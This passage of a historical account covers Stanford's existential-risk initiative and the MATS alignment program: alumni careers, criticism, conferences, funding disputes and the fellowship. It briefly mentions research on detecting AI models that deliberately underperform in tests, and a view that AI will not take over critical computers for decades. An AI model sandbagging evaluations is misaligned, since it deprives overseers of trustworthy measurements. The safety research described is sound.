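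These figures show where alumni are now, but they don't measure how much MATS helped them get there. MATS requires strong motivation to work on alignment, so many alumni would probably have entered the field by another route. Participants in summer 2023 were asked what they might have done otherwise and could choose more than one answer. Half chose independent research, 46 percent studying on their own and 41 percent working at a technology company. Seventeen also filled in an optional comparison, and all of them thought their summer would have been less useful without MATS, eight of them much less, though people who enjoyed the program had more reason to fill it in. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, and could start with the 63 or so on the 2026 waiting list.

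The strongest individual case from the SERI period is Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS and then co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. Hobbhahn, now its chief executive, has said that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." A response in the 2024 survey is nearly identical. By summer 2023 Hobbhahn had returned to MATS as a guest speaker. A founder's account isn't proof, but a founder knows how the organization came about and gains no obvious advantage by crediting someone else.

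Joseph Bloom joined MATS after the split, in the winter 2023–24 cohort, the first without the SERI name. His mentor was Neel Nanda, who had been a mentor since the program was part of SERI. Bloom became Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, where his team has studied how to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests. Jay Bailey also trained under Nanda, in winter 2022–23, and did not win a place in Berkeley, but said the training had helped to settle whether to pursue that kind of research.

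### Criticism

In 2023 critics argued that programs such as MATS were trying to expand the field of AI safety too quickly. MATS responded in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* by pointing to its selection of applicants, its curriculum and the coaches who supported participants between meetings with mentors. But in MATS's own review of that summer, Drew and colleagues thought that some participants were unlikely to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that better screening could have identified them in advance.

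A more serious worry is that MATS trains people whom AI companies then hire, and that some of them end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, an organizer replied that mentors had rated the typical participant 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and had rated 85 percent of participants 6 or above. The organizer agreed that young researchers at these companies might drift from their original aims or find it hard to raise an alarm, and said MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture. The ratings only partly address this worry, because mentors gave them during the program, before anyone had spent two years at a company with a salary and colleagues to lose.

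Data on where people went would be more useful, but there is little of it. In the 2024 analysis, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more able. Two were at Anthropic, one on the team that does the initial large-scale training of its models and the other splitting their time between that work and alignment. The third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety. The three made up about 4 percent of the roughly 80 respondents, though two of them replied too late to be included in the published charts and statistics. Former participants who had left safety work may also have been less likely to respond.

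The 2025 survey can't show how many alumni had joined AI companies. Its table of employers puts 80 percent of the summer 2023 respondents at a leading AI company and 90 percent at an AI safety organization, so either the categories overlap heavily or someone coded the answers wrongly. Even an accurate count would not resolve the main disagreement, which is whether such hires are a success or part of the problem. Some people regard safety research inside a company as the most direct way to make its models safer, while others think it mainly helps the company build and sell stronger models.

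## Conferences and a fellowship for Stanford students, up to 2026

While MATS moved away from Stanford, SERI concentrated on the university. Its annual conference began in 2021 as an online event open to people worldwide and later became a one-day symposium on campus. The summer fellowship, which took applicants from anywhere in 2021 and 2022, now accepts only Stanford students.

### Two online conferences

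SERI held its first conference online on 17 and 18 April 2021. The speakers included Toby Ord; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook; Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty; and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The theme was existential risk in general. The organizers wanted to attract faculty, professionals and students who were set on a career in the field, and they set aside time for people to find mentors, collaborators, employers or funders. Attendance was free, and attendees could get a free copy of *The Precipice*.

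Founders Pledge took the participant list as evidence that Stanford's name could bring important people together. It also said SERI's conferences were about "existential risk and longtermism". Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices, and many effective altruists hold it.

The second conference, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was also free and online. It was mainly for faculty, graduate students and professionals, and undergraduates had to show that they already knew the subject well. The organizers' announcement, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* (2022), named three speakers: Russell; William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism; and Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

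### The 2023 conference and cascading risks

The third conference, from 20 to 22 April 2023, was hybrid, with room for about 80 people at Stanford, and SERI asked scholars to submit papers. SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* lists among the keynote speakers Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who has written about the dangers of space expansion. Luby and Edwards also gave keynotes, and more than 40 other people were due to speak.

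SERI gave some preference for in-person places at Stanford to people who had worked on several kinds of risk, and encouraged almost everyone else to attend online. In *2023 Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, it told a prospective student that the sessions would require little or no technical background. The theme was how risks combine, so the conference would have no long sessions on AI or nuclear war alone.

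The idea was that one catastrophe can trigger or worsen another. In its call for papers, *Third Annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*, SERI asked how "merely" catastrophic risks might together threaten the foundations of society. If they can, the line between global catastrophic and existential risks is less clear than the definitions suggest, because humanity might not recover from a combination of disasters that it could recover from separately. In CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, Luby gave the example of trade, which supports more than eight billion people and depends on trust. Several different disasters could destroy that trust, leaving communities far from the original disaster short of energy, water and food.

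Florian Jehn, of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, wrote a paper on how today's environmental policies would affect the survivors of an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from such a war could cause a nuclear winter, blocking sunlight and making crops fail. Farmers use too much nitrogen fertilizer, and governments are trying to reduce the pollution. But the survivors might have no artificial fertilizer, and extra nitrogen left in the environment could help them grow food. Limiting global warming could also make the cold of a nuclear winter worse.

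This shows why studying each risk separately can mislead, since a policy that reduces one danger may leave people less able to survive another. It is hardly a reason to keep polluting, because environmental damage is happening now, while the benefit would come only after a war that may never happen.

Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards published the conference proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (2023), that September. The proceedings contain an introduction, a conclusion and 19 papers on subjects ranging from biosecurity training to aesthetics. One paper is a report on SERI's own Cascading Risk Study, which Trond Arne Undheim, a research scholar at SERI, carried out through literature review, interviews, scenario planning and the design of a board game.

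For *Scenarios 2075* (2023), Undheim wrote five scenarios around technology, governance, business, social dynamics and the environment, and surveyed 145 experts. The experts did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction but were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They worried most about technology, especially AI combined with biotechnology. Their answer about 2075 concerns only extinction, so it does not rule out a collapse from which civilization would not recover. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* (2024), Undheim and Ahmad projected 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075 and matched them to the five scenarios, although any projection over 50 years depends heavily on its assumptions.

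### Longtermism

In its 2023 call for papers, SERI invited "constructive critiques" of the field, including its basis in longtermism, and the program listed discussions of "the ethics of radical longtermism". The organizers did not publish a conclusion about longtermism. None of the 19 papers has longtermism in its title, and CISAC's long account of the meeting does not mention it by name.

Dan Zimmer, who edited the proceedings with Undheim and Edwards, traced the concern about extinction by AI to a small group of transhumanists and futurists in the 1990s, and said that critics considered the field's philosophical basis too narrow. Attempts to save humankind in the twentieth century had too easily become excuses to exclude, dispossess or even exterminate some people, so Zimmer argued that decisions about what to sacrifice for survival should not belong to "a small, homogenous group of self-appointed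 specialists".

A longtermist could accept much of this, since Zimmer objected to who makes the decisions and did not deny that future people matter. But the warning applies especially to longtermism, because if the future could contain vastly more people than are alive now, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can seem to justify a great loss today. Philip Arthur looked for common ground instead. According to Futuribles' *A review of global existential risks*, his paper identified shorter-term policies on which "techno-utopian" and pluralist approaches converge.

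Luby and Edwards do not appear to have publicly endorsed or rejected longtermism, and their work covers much shorter periods than the millions of years some longtermists consider. In a 2019 lecture, which Stanford reported in *What's likely to cause human extinction*, Luby described three possible outcomes by 2100: extinction, a collapse with few survivors, or a thriving society. Many of today's children could live to see 2100, so his concern does not depend on a theory about the far future. Edwards's conference paper considered catastrophic climate change over the next two to three centuries.

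### Criticism in the press

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post used Stanford as the main example in an article about philanthropists' support for AI safety at universities. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the article as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses.

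Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million grant came eight months after SERI's launch, and SERI's fellows worked on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI safety. Tiku wrote, slightly misleadingly, that Open Philanthropy had given Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch SERI, which supported student research in AI safety.

Critics told Tiku that the AI safety movement was unscientific and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said that "the conversation is just hijacked." The investor Marc Andreessen objected instead that the movement's fears would slow the technology down.

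Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, agreed that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response but said that it and the larger dangers both arise because AI systems fail to behave as their programmers intend. That is at best partly true, because in Tiku's other example of a present harm, companies copying artists' work without payment, the systems may be doing exactly what the companies want. A paper that Ondrej Bohdal and colleagues presented at SERI's own 2023 conference is better evidence that the two concerns can coexist. It covered biased predictions and how they can spread when developers train new models on older, biased ones.

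Aaron Gertler, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, disputed the impression the figures gave. In a reply to Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, he wrote that the half billion was roughly everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI in eight years. Less than 5 percent of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and the like. Only a student who took a year off to organize full time in an expensive city might get $80,000. One organizer's typical budget, for food, books, software and a retreat, was about $7,500.

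These corrections don't settle how much influence Open Philanthropy had at Stanford, where it supplied nearly all of SERI's known general funding. SERI also sponsored Stanford AI Alignment, a student AI safety group. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organize the group, had written about recruiting students broadly and then "funneling" the most promising ones onward. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed its discussion courses. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish, but he considered the work really important.

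Luby and Edwards disagreed about AI itself. Edwards ruled out AI taking over the computers needed to end humanity, because he expected people to remain in control of such systems for another 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat, though because of ChatGPT he had come to think there should be room for AI safety. Luby found the arguments about AI more persuasive and had rearranged his lessons to emphasize the imminent risks, but he said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

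Edwards's main complaint was that AI safety researchers often bypassed expert review by posting drafts on shared online forums and revising them after reading the comments, though this produced very readable work. SERI contributed to this practice, since participants in the first MATS trial wrote such posts. Its conference proceedings only partly addressed the problem, because the call for papers had promised "light editing" and did not mention peer review. Edwards was pleased that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department as "a regular Stanford class", which neither students nor outside experts would run.

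### One-day symposia

SERI held another conference in 2024. SERI's website and Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* both list the proceedings, but the conference's exact date, format, audience and theme are hard to establish.

On 4 April 2025, SERI held a symposium at Stanford's Bechtel Conference Center from nine to five. Up to 180 people could attend for free, and others could watch online. The speakers were to be specialists from around the Bay Area. The theme was how global problems interact with the policies meant to reduce them, which was close to the 2023 theme.

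The next symposium, on 3 April 2026, was held in the same building and was again open to people online. In-person places ran out in advance. The theme was emerging technologies, with an emphasis on governance and technical solutions. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* gives a full program, which divides roughly as follows, excluding the opening and closing sessions.

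| Subject | Sessions | Minutes | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Emerging technology; geopolitics; effects on society | 120 | 5 |
| Weapons | Weapons of mass destruction; public views of strategic risks | 90 | 6 |
| Biodefense | Politics and economics; practical solutions | 75 | 4 |
| Climate and environment | Technology, energy and the environment | 30 | 1 |

The first AI session was a talk by Russell on emerging technology in general, so the AI total may be a little high, and the session on weapons of mass destruction may have covered biological weapons too. Even so, climate clearly got the least time, with a single talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson. Climate had been the most popular subject among fellowship applicants in 2020.

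Most of the speakers worked at universities, policy institutes or biosecurity organizations. Gottemoeller, who had taken part in the 2021 conference, returned, and Colin Kahl, a former co-director of CISAC who became a US undersecretary of defense, spoke about AI and geopolitics. Nobody on the AI panels came from an AI company. The 2026 program resembles that of an ordinary security conference, though SERI still had some contact with effective altruism, since someone advertised both symposia on the movement's online forum.

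### The fellowship since 2023

It is unclear whether the summer fellowship ran in 2023 or 2024. SERI's website has pages of featured projects only for 2020 and 2021, but SERI also had 33 fellows in 2022, so a missing page doesn't mean there was no fellowship that year.

By 2025 the fellowship was open only to Stanford students. *SERI Summer Fellowship* invited applications until 15 April for ten weeks of full-time research, with weekly advice from a mentor who could be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert.

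The 2026 program had the same length and the same kind of mentoring. Fellows had to work full time on campus, where SERI gave them space in Encina Hall, and attend small weekly seminars with researchers in the field. At the end they produced a poster and gave a presentation. The stipend was $8,000, which was $500 more than in 2020 but worth less after inflation.

CISAC's listing for summer 2026 gives the dates as 22 June to 28 August 2025. The year must be a misprint, because those dates fell on a Sunday and a Thursday in 2025 but on a Monday and a Friday in 2026, as they had for the first fellowship in 2020.

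Undergraduates and master's students could apply if they would still be at Stanford the following year. The detailed eligibility rules do not include doctoral students, although the same listing says the program is open to all current students. These rules would have excluded Nicholas Emery-Xu, who modelled technology races in 2021, because he studied at another university and probably also because he was a doctoral student. However, a campus program gives every fellow the daily contact that remote fellows lacked in 2022.

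A notice on the listing shows 164 active applications, about half the number in 2022. That is a lot for a single university, though some may have been incomplete. SERI does not appear to have published the number of places, so the acceptance rate is unknown. No list of the fellows or projects from 2025 or 2026 is readily available.

It is also unclear who pays for SERI now. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to SERI ends with the $630,000 for general support, and CISAC names no donor for the 2026 stipends. The fellowship need not cost much. Twenty stipends at the 2026 rate would total $160,000, before staff and events.
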